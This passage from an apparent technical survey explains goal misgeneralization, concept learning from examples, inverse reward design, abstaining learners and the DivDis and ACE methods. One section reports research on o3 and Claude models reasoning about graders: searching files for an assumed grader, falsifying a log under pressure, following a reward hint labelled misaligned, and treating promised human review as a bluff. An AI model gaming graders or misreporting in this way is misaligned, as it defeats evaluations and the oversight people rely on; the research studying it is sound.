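The networks' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images only weakly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Average accuracy can also hide disagreement. On ObjectNet, the networks' accuracy varied little, but two networks typically gave different answers for half of the images, compared with about a quarter for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. A larger network first trained on a much bigger set of images was more accurate, but its copies also diverged on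 the stress tests.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a network to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, using photographs from four types of camera. The copies varied more on a fifth type not used in training. Two of them had nearly identical *calibration* (how well their stated probabilities matched the actual rate of disease) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

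D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then tested the versions on sentences where grammar settles the answer but a stereotype about a profession might suggest another. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. So the data had not determined how much a version would rely on the stereotype as a proxy.

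Differences between networks trained with different random seeds are good evidence that the training data did not fully determine what they would learn. Agreement between the networks is much weaker evidence that they learned the intended concept, because they may all have learned the same easily available proxy, as the networks that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues pooled did.

### Language models that reason about their graders

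The reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes before answering occasionally included remarks that a task looked like a test of alignment. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced such remarks back through saved checkpoints of a training run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues later planted beliefs about the grader in the same run.

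The share of transcripts with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests during the run, although the run had not trained the model on such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill. A broader category, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call *metagaming*, rose on both kinds of test. It covers reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described. The model also began to search its files for a grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in at least one test metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

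Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without any stated reasoning about a grader, so counting only stated reasoning will miss some cases.

These tests were designed to elicit the behaviour, and it is much rarer in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples involved different models, so the rates aren't comparable. Both rates could be too low, since some of the vocabulary is hard to recognize. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and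 the researchers noticed this only after a lot of manual reading.

Anthropic has reported similar observations in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. A card from April 2026 includes a section on Claude Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness of graders during training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a tendency to reason about how outputs will be graded, with "only modest behavioral effects". According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

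Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports a significant rate of reasoning about being graded, and says that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment. A summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026) puts the rate at about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader, and about 3% in deployment. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that this changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

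### One set of transcripts, several motives

Even a detailed transcript may not show why a model did something. In one of OpenAI's tests, the late o3 checkpoint falsified a log under pressure 95.2% of the time. After alignment training, the released model did so 0.7% of the time, and metagaming in the same test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had just stopped writing about oversight. In another test, on an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly fell.

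*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simplified test in which prompts gave the model an instruction and a hint that doing something else would earn a reward. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. When told that a human would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided this was a bluff. It didn't follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it probably wasn't just confused.

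Some readers concluded that o3 simply wanted a high reward on the task in front of it. One of the researchers replied that the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". A model might also seek reward to protect a hidden goal from further training, which would be much more worrying. Researchers could try to separate the two motives by giving the model a chance to be honest. But when asked almost any question that touched on reward, the model speculated at length about what the testers wanted it to think, and this speculation could support nearly any interpretation.

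A commenter disagreed, arguing that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid cheating this openly because that would prompt its developers to train the behaviour away. The researcher answered that this checkpoint had not yet been through training that penalized looking misaligned. The researcher added that developers rarely respond to such cheating with heavy retraining, so a model with a hidden goal might risk little by cheating. The researcher doubted that o3 could carry out a long-term plan, but still thought the transcripts could not rule out a hidden long-term goal.

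Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards applies here too. The commenter's conclusion depends on an assumption about how cautiously a model with a hidden goal would act. The researcher rejects that assumption without disputing anything in the transcripts.

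## Studies of how people and machines infer what a teacher meant

Given the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples of a concept, people usually guess "powers of two". "Even numbers", "numbers under 80" and "powers of two except 4 and 32" fit just as well. People often infer the intended concept from so few examples, and psychologists have proposed several assumptions that would let people do this. Engineers have built some of these assumptions into machines.

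### The size principle

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people one or four numbers that a hidden computer program accepted, all between 1 and 100, and asked them to rate how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every power of two close to 1 and nearly every other number close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they favoured numbers of about the same size.

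Tenenbaum's explanation starts from the assumption that the examples come at random from within the concept. If a concept h has |h| members, each has a probability of 1/|h| of being the next example. For n examples that all belong to h,

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

Under the *size principle*, three examples that fit both a concept with 10 members and one with 100 favour the smaller concept by 1,000 to 1, because the larger one would probably have produced an example outside the smaller. In the number game, there are six powers of two and 50 even numbers, so one example that fits both concepts favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 8 to 1, and four such examples do so by about 4,800 to 1.

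A learner that judged concepts by size alone would always choose the bare list of examples, because that is the smallest concept that fits. It would also prefer "powers of two except 4 and 32" to "powers of two", since the first has only four members and the same four examples favour it by about 5 to 1. Only the prior can prevent this, by giving such concepts low probability. The 5,083 candidates in Tenenbaum's model were all either familiar mathematical properties or unbroken intervals, so they included no contrived exceptions. The size principle therefore explains how people choose among concepts they find natural, but not why those concepts seem natural, which was Goodman's question about "green" and "grue".

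The model predicts a rating by averaging over the candidates, weighted by their probability. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version that ignored size and 47% for one that always chose the smallest concept. The experiment had only eight people and the model had two adjustable parameters, but the model accounted for 98% of the variation in an experiment on learning new words. People who saw three Dalmatians given a made-up name took the name to mean Dalmatians, while people who saw only one were less sure how broadly it applied.

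### Examples drawn from a concept and examples that merely occurred

The size principle depends on how the examples came about. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, contrast *strong sampling*, where examples come at random from within the concept, with *weak sampling*, where they come at random from everything there is and somebody then labels each one as inside or outside the concept. Under weak sampling, every concept that fits the labels makes them equally probable, so a concept's size gives no reason to prefer it.

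The parcel robot's deliveries were closer to weak sampling. The robot chose where to leave each parcel and the camera responded, so every likelihood in the calculation was 1. Suppose the company had instead shown the robot a few photographs drawn at random from all possible correct deliveries. If the goal were "on something red", some would probably show parcels on red cars or red blankets. If every photograph showed a parcel on a mat, that would count against the goal, even though no photograph contradicts it.

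Researchers dispute whether people reason this way. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, found that adults and children understood a new word more narrowly after three similar examples than after one, as the size principle predicts. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation based on attention and memory, in which seeing similar objects side by side highlights what they share. The effect reversed when they showed the objects one at a time.

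Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each to find out which difference in procedure was responsible, and found that it was the order of the trials. When participants saw the single examples first, three examples narrowed their interpretation by between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, even if the objects appeared one at a time. When the sets of three came first, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed, probably because someone who has just seen three green peppers still has them in mind when a single green pepper appears. This finding removes the main evidence for the rival account, but Zettersten, Cutler and Lew-Williams, in *Active information-seeking in support of learning extensions of novel words*, still list attention, memory and the comparison of examples among the explanations under debate.

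A more direct test keeps the examples the same and changes who picks them. In a separate experiment from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum gave learners one labelled object. Either a teacher then pointed out two more, or the learners picked two themselves and the experimenter confirmed them. Both groups had three objects of the same narrow kind, but only the teacher's choices could be treated as examples drawn from the concept. Adults generalized more narrowly when the teacher had chosen, by 1.49 standard deviations, though only 14 adults took part.

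Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated this experiment five times. The effect always went in the same direction, but it ranged in size from 0.17 to 0.71 and was statistically significant only twice. Combining these results with the original ones gave an estimate of 0.53, about a third of the original figure for adults. People seem to take the source of examples into account, but much less consistently than an ideal reasoner would.

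People show the same sensitivity when learning grammar. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* reports that adults learning simple syntax treated the absence of a kind of sentence as evidence that it was ungrammatical, but only when the way the sentences were generated justified that inference.

### Examples chosen to teach

A good teacher does better than drawing examples at random. Shafto and colleagues call this *pedagogical sampling* and describe it with two equations. The teacher picks an example d for a concept h according to how strongly it would lead the learner to believe in h:

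P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

If α is 0, the teacher picks any example that fits, and as α grows, the teacher increasingly favours the most helpful ones. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's habits as the likelihood:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random and apply the two equations in turn until the numbers stop changing.

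Suppose the parcel robot is choosing between two equally likely goals, "on the mat" and "on something red". Its designer can show it one delivery, on either a red mat or a red blanket, and α is 1. A designer who means "on something red" and picks at random will show the mat half the time, so a robot that sees the mat gives "on the mat" a probability of 2/3. But for a thoughtful designer who means "on something red", showing the mat would give her goal a probability of only 1/3, while showing the blanket would make it certain, so she shows the mat only one time in four. A robot that accounts for this raises the probability of "on the mat" to 4/5, and so on.

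| What the robot assumes about the delivery on the mat | Probability of "on the mat" |
|---|---|
| It merely occurred, and somebody labelled it | 0.50 |
| It came at random from the concept | 0.67 |
| A teacher chose it (one round of reasoning) | 0.80 |
| A teacher chose it (two rounds) | 0.86 |
| A teacher chose it (many rounds) | Close to 1 |

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a "rectangle game". Eighteen of them first acted as teachers. They saw a rectangle on a board and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else locate it. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle.

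All the students then drew a rectangle from two labelled points. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle tended to draw it with those points in its corners. Those who had picked the points themselves showed no such tendency. The prediction failed when one point was inside and the other outside. Students who had already taught put the inside point near a corner, but students who had only learned did the opposite. Perhaps people need practice as teachers before they can read harder examples this way.

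Human teaching also contains patterns that a learning program can use. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught regular expressions (formulas for matching text) by giving strings that did or didn't match. Their examples came in clusters, so the grouping and order carried information that random examples lack. The researchers added reasoning about these patterns to an existing learning algorithm as a proof of concept.

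### Tie-breakers that learners acquire

When an adult holds up an unfamiliar object and calls it a "dax", the word could refer to its shape, colour or material. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed that two- and three-year-olds usually extend such a name to objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture is different, a tendency called the *shape bias*.

Children seem to learn from examples that object names go with shape. In a study published in 2002, Smith and colleagues played with 17-month-olds once a week for seven weeks and taught them four invented names. The objects that shared a name had the same shape but differed in other ways. Afterwards, when the children heard a name for an object they had never seen, they applied it to other objects of the same shape. They also learned object names outside the laboratory faster than children without the training.

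Goodman had called a belief of this kind an *overhypothesis*. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single colour in each will expect a new bag to be all blue after seeing one blue marble from it. The shape bias works because adults also mostly group solid objects by shape when they name them. It would mislead children about words for substances such as sand, but children tend to extend those words by material instead. A learned tie-breaker is useful only to the extent that the present teacher resembles earlier ones.

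Language models can acquire something comparable. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a test called AmbiBench and gave it to both people and models. Each sentence in the test has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The test uses six such features, in three pairs.

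In one part of the test, participants saw two labelled sentences that didn't show which feature mattered, along with an instruction that either named the feature or concealed it. When the instruction named it, people got perfect scores on five of the six tasks. The largest OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close, and most other models did poorly. When the instruction concealed the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, except on negation, where people scored 100%. Unlike the models, they apparently assumed that a "not" was the feature that mattered.

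In the other part, participants labelled up to 20 sentences in a row and saw the correct answer after each. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the participants, who may have become tired or distracted. Both did much worse than an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which answers perfectly once the examples distinguish the two features.

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci, a model without human-feedback training, on 272 ambiguous sequences from four of the tasks. On the other two tasks, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 overall and seemed to do better on the first eight sentences. Fine-tuning on similar sequences in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. The model needed ambiguous examples to get better at resolving ambiguity, much as the children needed groups of objects that differed in everything but shape.

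The models date from 2022, so their ranking against people is out of date. The comparison between the two kinds of fine-tuning is more likely to remain useful, because it concerns what the training data must contain. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can work out which task somebody had in mind. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes followed a hint about reward after being told in its prompt that this was unwanted, so its problem was not a failure to understand the request.

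### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to a reward function written by a designer. They compare it to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, the designer could have written a different reward function, and had a particular environment in mind when writing this one.

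In their model, the reward for a path is a weighted sum, w · φ. The list φ counts the path's features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and w gives the weight of each feature. The designer wants the weights w* but writes w̃. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in the training world. The true value of its behaviour there is w* · φ̃, and the better that behaviour is, the more likely the designer is to write w̃:

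P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w* · φ̃) ÷ Z(w*)

The number β sets how competent the designer is. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer might have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w* · φ̃) ÷ Z(w*)

Dividing by Z also prevents a candidate from gaining credibility just by giving every path a high value.

Suppose the designer could write either "prefer dirt", which produces a path with no grass, or "ignore the terrain", which produces a path with four grass squares. Let β be 1. If each grass square lowers the true reward by 1, the designer writes "prefer dirt" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. If grass doesn't affect the true reward, the two are equally good and the probability is 50%. Reading "prefer dirt" therefore roughly doubles the odds that the designer dislikes grass.

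The training world contains no lava, so the lava count is 0 on every path the robot could take there, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay at the prior, even if the written reward function gives lava a weight of 0.

Finding Z takes a lot of computation because it requires planning a path for every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of these reward functions. The second treats the written reward as though the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, then applies inverse reinforcement learning. The robot's model uses a larger β for a designer assumed to be more competent.

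### Planning when the reward is uncertain

A robot that knows the lava weight is uncertain can still drive through lava if it maximizes average reward. Suppose the short route crosses one lava square and is worth 10 plus the lava weight, while a detour is worth 6. The robot samples three plausible lava weights: 5, 0 and −10. These average about −1.7, so the short route is worth about 8.3 on average, and the robot takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case would value the short route at 0 and take the detour.

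Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning of this kind. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as preferring actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions. Worst-case planning needs a reference point because the zero point of each feature is arbitrary. Moving a zero point shifts the value of every path equally under any one reward function, but the size of the shift differs between reward functions, so it can change which path has the best worst case. If the reference point is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour in training, the robot falls back on routes like those in training, and this worked best in the researchers' preliminary comparison.

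"Inverse Reward Design" compared robots that inferred the designer's goal with robots that took the written reward literally, using a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. The robots that inferred the goal touched lava in a smaller share of runs.

In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, one sensor's readings for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass. The written reward used one sensor's readings, and the robot could not tell whether the designer had meant the other's. It headed for the target on which both sensors agreed. A parcel robot that carries the mat back to the doorstep hedges in the same way.

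In the more realistic versions, the robot had no ready-made category for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers whose pattern depended on the terrain, and the simulated designer chose a reward without taking lava into account. The robot still avoided lava when the designer fitted the reward directly to these numbers. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

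The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, some at random, with no human designer involved, so Lavaland tests the inference and the planning but not the assumption about how people write rewards. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything new, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to have to ask its designer in such cases, and they note that the method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward.

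### When nobody chose the examples to teach

Each of these inferences requires knowing where the examples came from. Designers seldom choose training data the way teachers choose examples in the rectangle game. They use what is cheap or already available. The hospitals in the pneumonia study did not select their X-rays to teach a network about lungs, and a delivery company might train its robot on the nearest street, where every house has a mat.

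A learner that wrongly assumes strong sampling becomes more confident in its mistake with each example. Suppose the intended concept has 100 members, but the teacher draws examples from only 10 of them because they are convenient. After three examples, the learner favours the narrow concept containing just those 10 by 1,000 to 1, and after ten examples by ten billion to 1. A learner that assumes weak sampling stays undecided between the two concepts, so it still has a reason to ask which one the teacher meant.

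People make the same mistake when someone wrongly tells them that a teacher chose the examples. In another experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 28 participants each chose three lines to teach a category of line lengths, and nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long one. Another 84 people then saw three lines, either chosen by these teachers or drawn at random, and the experimenters told them, truly or falsely, how the lines had been chosen. The people who saw random lines but believed that a teacher had chosen them generalized the most narrowly of the four groups. Random lines tend to cover a smaller range than a teacher's, and these people took that range to be deliberate.

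Even sincere teachers can mislead a learner who considers more possibilities than they do. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes a 2023 study by Rosie Aboody and colleagues in which 20 people chose examples to teach a rule to 200 others. Only about half of the learners fully learned it. The researchers also gave the teachers' examples to a model of an ideal learner. When the model considered 55 or fewer candidate rules, 75% of the sets of examples led it to the right one, but when it considered 95, only 55% did. Apparently, the teachers had ruled out the alternatives that occurred to them, but the learners considered others. A neural network's candidates include metal tokens and patterns of pixels, which a designer is even less likely to think of ruling out.

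Teachers also depart from the model in ways that nobody has fully explained. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025) found that people teaching bead patterns chose simpler necklaces than pedagogical sampling predicts. A penalty for complexity did not fully account for the difference, but the pedagogical model still predicted their choices better than a preference for simplicity alone.

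Inverse reward design has a similar weakness. If the company copied its reward function from an older robot, the function reflects the places where that robot worked, and the new robot would interpret it against the wrong environment. If a designer had considered lava and deliberately given it a weight of 0, the robot would make pointless detours around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their one simple model of designers' errors does not cover systematic bias. Lowering α or β makes a learner more cautious about its teacher's skill, but somebody has to choose those values, and the right ones can't be determined from ambiguous examples.

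Ordinary network training avoids these mistakes because it doesn't make the inference. In the description-length account of learning, the recipient already has the inputs, and only the labels need to be sent. The network therefore learns nothing about the goal from the designer's choice of inputs. If a careful designer showed it 10,000 deliveries to red mats and none to red blankets, the absence of blankets would not count as evidence against the goal "on something red".

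## Tests of methods for finding and separating the candidate goals

Ordinary training leaves a network with one explanation that fits its data and no record of the others. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) want a learner to detect when its training data fit several explanations, and to ask a person about them only when necessary. They call this *inductive ambiguity identification*. In their version of the tank story, a network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day. The learner they want would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for clarification.

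A learner can also ask about the wrong thing. Suppose the network classifies pictures by brightness and asks questions only to find out how bright a picture must be to count as a Soviet tank. It shows a person blank images of medium brightness, and the person answers "not a Soviet tank" each time because there are no tanks in them. The network now treats only very bright pictures as Soviet tanks, but it hasn't discovered that another idea fits. A bright picture of an American tank would be a much better question, because "Soviet tank" and "sunny day" predict different answers.

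A Bayesian classifier with a variable for how much the light matters could in principle pick out that picture, because its predictions would be uncertain for every picture whose label depended on that variable. Taylor and colleagues point out that finding the right variables is hard in practice, and that neural networks are notoriously overconfident.

### Learners that abstain

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a strict standard for a learner that recognizes the limits of its data. The learner may answer "I don't know" up to a number of times fixed in advance, but with high probability it must never give a wrong answer. The cases may arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent, so the guarantee doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones.

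If the candidate set is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple procedure meets this standard:

1. Keep every candidate that fits the labels so far.
2. When a new case arrives, work out what each remaining candidate predicts.
3. If they all agree, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, abstain, obtain the correct answer, and discard every candidate that predicted something else.

Each abstention removes at least one candidate, so a learner with eight candidates abstains at most seven times. A parcel robot with four candidate goals would abstain at most three times. It would deliver to ordinary houses, where all four goals agree, and abstain at the house whose mat has blown away. The limit for eight candidates is as high as seven because the learner doesn't choose its cases. If it could ask questions that always split the remaining candidates in half, it would need only three answers.

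In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One unknown customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another unknown customer is there to prevent it. With ten regular customers there are 90 possible pairs, so the procedure abstains at most 89 times. A learner that only memorized the outcome for each group of customers might have to abstain 1,024 times.

Some infinite candidate sets are also manageable. Suppose each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. An agent has found that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A stretch with (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2. The cost of (0, 0, 1) could still be anything, so the agent abstains. With d features, it abstains at most d times. An agent that guessed plausible weights instead might keep taking the same route forever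 and never discover a cheaper one.

Noise greatly increases the number of times a learner may have to abstain. The procedure of Li, Littman and Walsh may abstain 738 times when estimating the chance that a biased coin lands heads to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

The guarantee of correct answers holds only if the true concept is in the candidate set. But if the set contained every possible function, some grue-like candidate would disagree with the rest about each new case, so the learner would abstain on everything it had not already seen. Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient procedures of this kind existed only for simple candidate sets, such as short lists and weighted sums of a few features. A neural network can represent far more functions than these sets contain, so later researchers looked for ways to extract a short list of plausible candidates from a network.

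### Diversify and Disambiguate

Training several networks separately doesn't produce a list of different candidate goals, because the networks tend to learn the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) therefore trains different candidates together. In its running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so "which animal" and "which background" fit the labels equally well. The method, DivDis, also uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting, including cows on sand and camels on grass.

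DivDis trains one network with several *heads*, which are separate output layers that share everything before them. Training minimizes the sum

L = Σ L_label + λ₁ Σ L_shared + λ₂ Σ L_balance

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

- L_label penalizes each head for errors on the labelled pictures.
- L_shared penalizes each pair of heads for the *mutual information* between their answers on the unlabelled pictures, which is how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
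- L_balance penalizes a head if its mix of answers on the unlabelled pictures differs from an expected mix, such as half cows and half camels.

Simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing could produce two heads that rely on the same feature, because a head that gave the opposite of another head's answer on every unlabelled picture would disagree with it completely. The table shows the penalties for four possible second heads when the first head identifies the animal and the four combinations of animal and background are equally common among the unlabelled pictures.

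| Second head's answers on unlabelled pictures | Disagreement with first head | Mutual information | Balance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | 0% | 1 bit | 0 |
| The opposite of the first head's answer | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| The background | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Only the head that identifies the background avoids both penalties. The table also shows that the balance term is needed, because a head that always answers "cow" never varies its answers and is therefore independent of every other head.

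In the second stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' answers differ and asks a person to label the top few. It keeps the head that gets the most of these pictures right. Labelling random pictures also works and can happen before training, but many of those labels are wasted on pictures where the heads agree. A person can also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at heatmaps that show which part of each picture a head relies on.

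Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the labelled data appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method classified worst, such as waterbirds in front of land. With two heads, DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained independently. Adding the selection stage to the independent pair raised its score only to 36.0%, so most of the benefit came from training the heads to differ. On this dataset and a similar one of celebrity faces, DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

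Another test of DivDis used the pictures of digits above photographs that had led ordinary networks to ignore the photographs completely. When the digits and photographs no longer matched, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis got more than 75% right. A single label was enough to choose the better head. A realistic medical test involved recognizing tumours in tissue from a hospital that was missing from the labelled data. DivDis scored 90.4%, and the best of five other methods scored 86.7%.

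DivDis was less successful on the original celebrity dataset, where the misleading feature did not match the label perfectly. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using worst-group accuracy, but no rival got above 40.6% without that information.

### Dependence on the unlabelled examples

DivDis can separate two concepts only if they disagree on some of the unlabelled examples. The *mix rate* is the proportion of unlabelled examples on which they disagree. A company could cheaply collect thousands of unlabelled photographs of houses for its parcel robot, but if every house had its mat at the door, the photographs would not help DivDis separate "on the mat" from "by the door".

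The mutual-information term also works best at a mix rate of 50%. At 10%, a perfect animal head and a perfect background head would agree on nine pictures out of ten, and their answers would have about 0.53 bits of mutual information. Training could reduce that penalty by making one head worse. D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree*, trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on the new data, so it works best when the concepts disagree on every unlabelled example.

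Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the mix rate in the digits and photographs in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Each method did best at the mix rate theory predicted, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from it. They always used the better of the heads, so the loss came from failing to find the right candidate, and no selection stage could have recovered it.

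The choice of network also mattered. In standard tests, using the second-best architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues adjusted the unlabelled data so that one type of network generalized correctly while another did no better than chance, then adjusted it again to reverse the result. Many functions fit the labels and disagree with the first head in the required way, so the network's inductive biases still determine which one becomes the second head. Training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement.

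### Selective disagreement

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, changed which examples the heads have to disagree about. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It requires a minimum mix rate, which the designer sets. With 1,000 unlabelled images, two heads and a minimum of 10%, it works as follows:

1. For each image, multiply the first head's probability of "yes" by the second head's probability of "no". Then do the same with the answers swapped.
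2. Select the 50 images with the highest product for each of the two combinations.
3. Train the heads to give those opposite answers more confidently, while still fitting the labelled data.
4. Repeat the selection with the updated heads.

In practice, ACE selects images from each small batch and gradually raises the minimum from zero. The heads may agree or disagree on the remaining 900 images without penalty. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts has the lowest possible loss if each kind of disagreement is at least as common as the designer assumed. DivDis and D-BAT have this property only at certain mix rates specific to each method.

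The researchers compared the methods on six image and text datasets. With its minimum set to 10%, ACE did best when the true mix rate was 10% and became less accurate as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. The designer therefore still has to supply a good estimate of the mix rate, although Daniels and colleagues propose inferring one from the loss on held-out data, which needs no labels from the new setting. Like Benoit and colleagues, the researchers used the true answers to match heads with concepts, so the scores don't reflect how hard it is to choose between the heads.

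One of their tests, *measurement tampering detection*, resembles the parcel robot's camera problem. A model has to tell whether good measurements reflect a good outcome or something has interfered with them. ACE was competitive with existing methods even though it did not use the untrusted measurements. Daniels and colleagues describe this as an early application to language models.

An earlier test from the company Aligned AI, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, shows how hard it is to measure this ability on its own. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". A program must produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75, and the company's own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%.

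One commenter argued that the benchmark was really about clustering, because an ordinary program could sort the pictures into four groups by appearance and build both classifiers from the groups, without accounting for the ambiguity of the goal. Another asked how to stop competitors from cropping the pictures to separate the faces from the words. The organizers responded by asking people not to, because cropping would rely on a person's knowledge of what the two features are. The task is easy with that knowledge, so most of the difficulty is in finding the features.

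### ACE in CoinRun

In the CoinRun test by Armstrong and colleagues, a standard agent learned to run to the right end of each level and mostly ignored coins in other places. The researchers also trained an ACE agent on the usual levels, where the coin is at the end, and it learned which situations earned a reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE used these recordings to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.

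A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two reward functions. For a second agent, a person looked at two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the functions scored highly, and chose the one with the coin. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the coin reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over random movement to the right |
|---|---|---|
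| Random movement to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin with monsters behind it, while the standard agent stayed on the left.

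The levels with moved coins showed that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were different goals, but not which one the designers wanted. The person provided that information, without any new reward, by choosing once between two pictures. The prudent agent did not use this information and never determined which goal was intended, but it did better than the standard agent because it pursued both. The designers had also helped by supplying levels that varied exactly the relevant feature.

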